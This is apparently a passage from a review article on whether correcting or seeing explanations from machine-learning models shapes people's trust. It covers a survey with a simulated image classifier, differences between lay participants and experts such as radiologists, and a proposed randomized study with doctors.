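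Feeling ownership of a model can also mislead experts. A radiologist who has spent months correcting a network may be slow to notice that it still relies on a hospital's mark on the images. The people who helped shape a model should probably not be its only auditors.

People respond to a model's reasons as well as to the control they have. In a survey for the sugar beet paper, Schramowski and colleagues recruited 106 people through Facebook and a student forum to watch a simulated AI learn to classify tiny black-and-white images. An image was positive if its two top corners were white. Over 30 images, the AI's accuracy rose in stages from 50 to 100 per cent. One group saw only its predictions and the right labels. Two others also saw red dots on the pixels that had supposedly mattered most. The dots settled on the two top corners for one of these groups and on the wrong pixels for the other.

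People who saw correct explanations or none became more confident that the AI had learned the right rule. Confidence did not rise significantly in the group that saw wrong explanations, even though the AI's predictions were just as good. That group also gave lower overall trust ratings than either of the others. Correct explanations did not significantly increase trust compared with having none.

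The participants watched the AI but never corrected it, so the survey shows that people care about a model's reasons, but not that correcting those reasons builds trust. Their caution was sensible, because a model that uses the wrong pixels will fail on other images. But an expert could regain too much trust if a correction improves the heat map more than the network.

### Would specialists react in the same way?

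Most of the evidence comes from lay people in sessions of about 10 to 25 minutes. They knew enough for the tasks, since almost anyone can recognise a face or tell hockey from baseball, but they had no patients to protect, no professional reputation at stake and hadn't used the model for months. In the feedback experiments by Honeycutt's and Smith-Renner's teams, no model really learned from people while they were using it. This kept the comparisons fair but removed the main reason to give feedback, which is to improve the model.

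Specialists may also be less sure of the right answer, even in tasks that look objective. A participant who moves a box onto a face knows the model was wrong, but a radiologist who redraws the edge of a lesion may only have a different opinion from the model, and other radiologists might disagree with both.

Some evidence suggests that experts are harder to persuade to trust algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which aversion to algorithms was often stronger among domain experts. Dietvorst and his co-authors cite a 2009 survey in which only 31 per cent of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions, though that was before deep learning.

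Experts may also judge models more carefully. Honeycutt and his co-authors cite a 2020 study of domain expertise and first impressions by Nourani, King and Ragan, which found that experts were more likely than novices to check a system's outputs and to base their reliance on how accurate those outputs were. These findings are compatible, because someone who checks a model will sometimes have good reason not to use it. If experts do check, token control should impress them less than it impresses students, but the studies by Dietvorst's team didn't test this.

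The earlier sections offer only indirect evidence from professionals. For example, the social workers distrusted a risk score with confusing features, which suggests that involving them in choosing and naming the features might have helped. In the studies that let people edit concepts, editing did not significantly change overall trust, but the participants were lay people.

In a more direct test, researchers would randomly assign doctors to correct a model, watch colleagues correct it, or do neither, and then have them all use the same finished model on real cases. The researchers would need to count separately how many of the model's right and wrong answers each group accepted. If the doctors who had corrected the model accepted more of its right answers than the other groups did, but no more of its wrong ones, their influence would have helped them use it better. If they also accepted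 more wrong answers, at least some of their extra trust would be misplaced.
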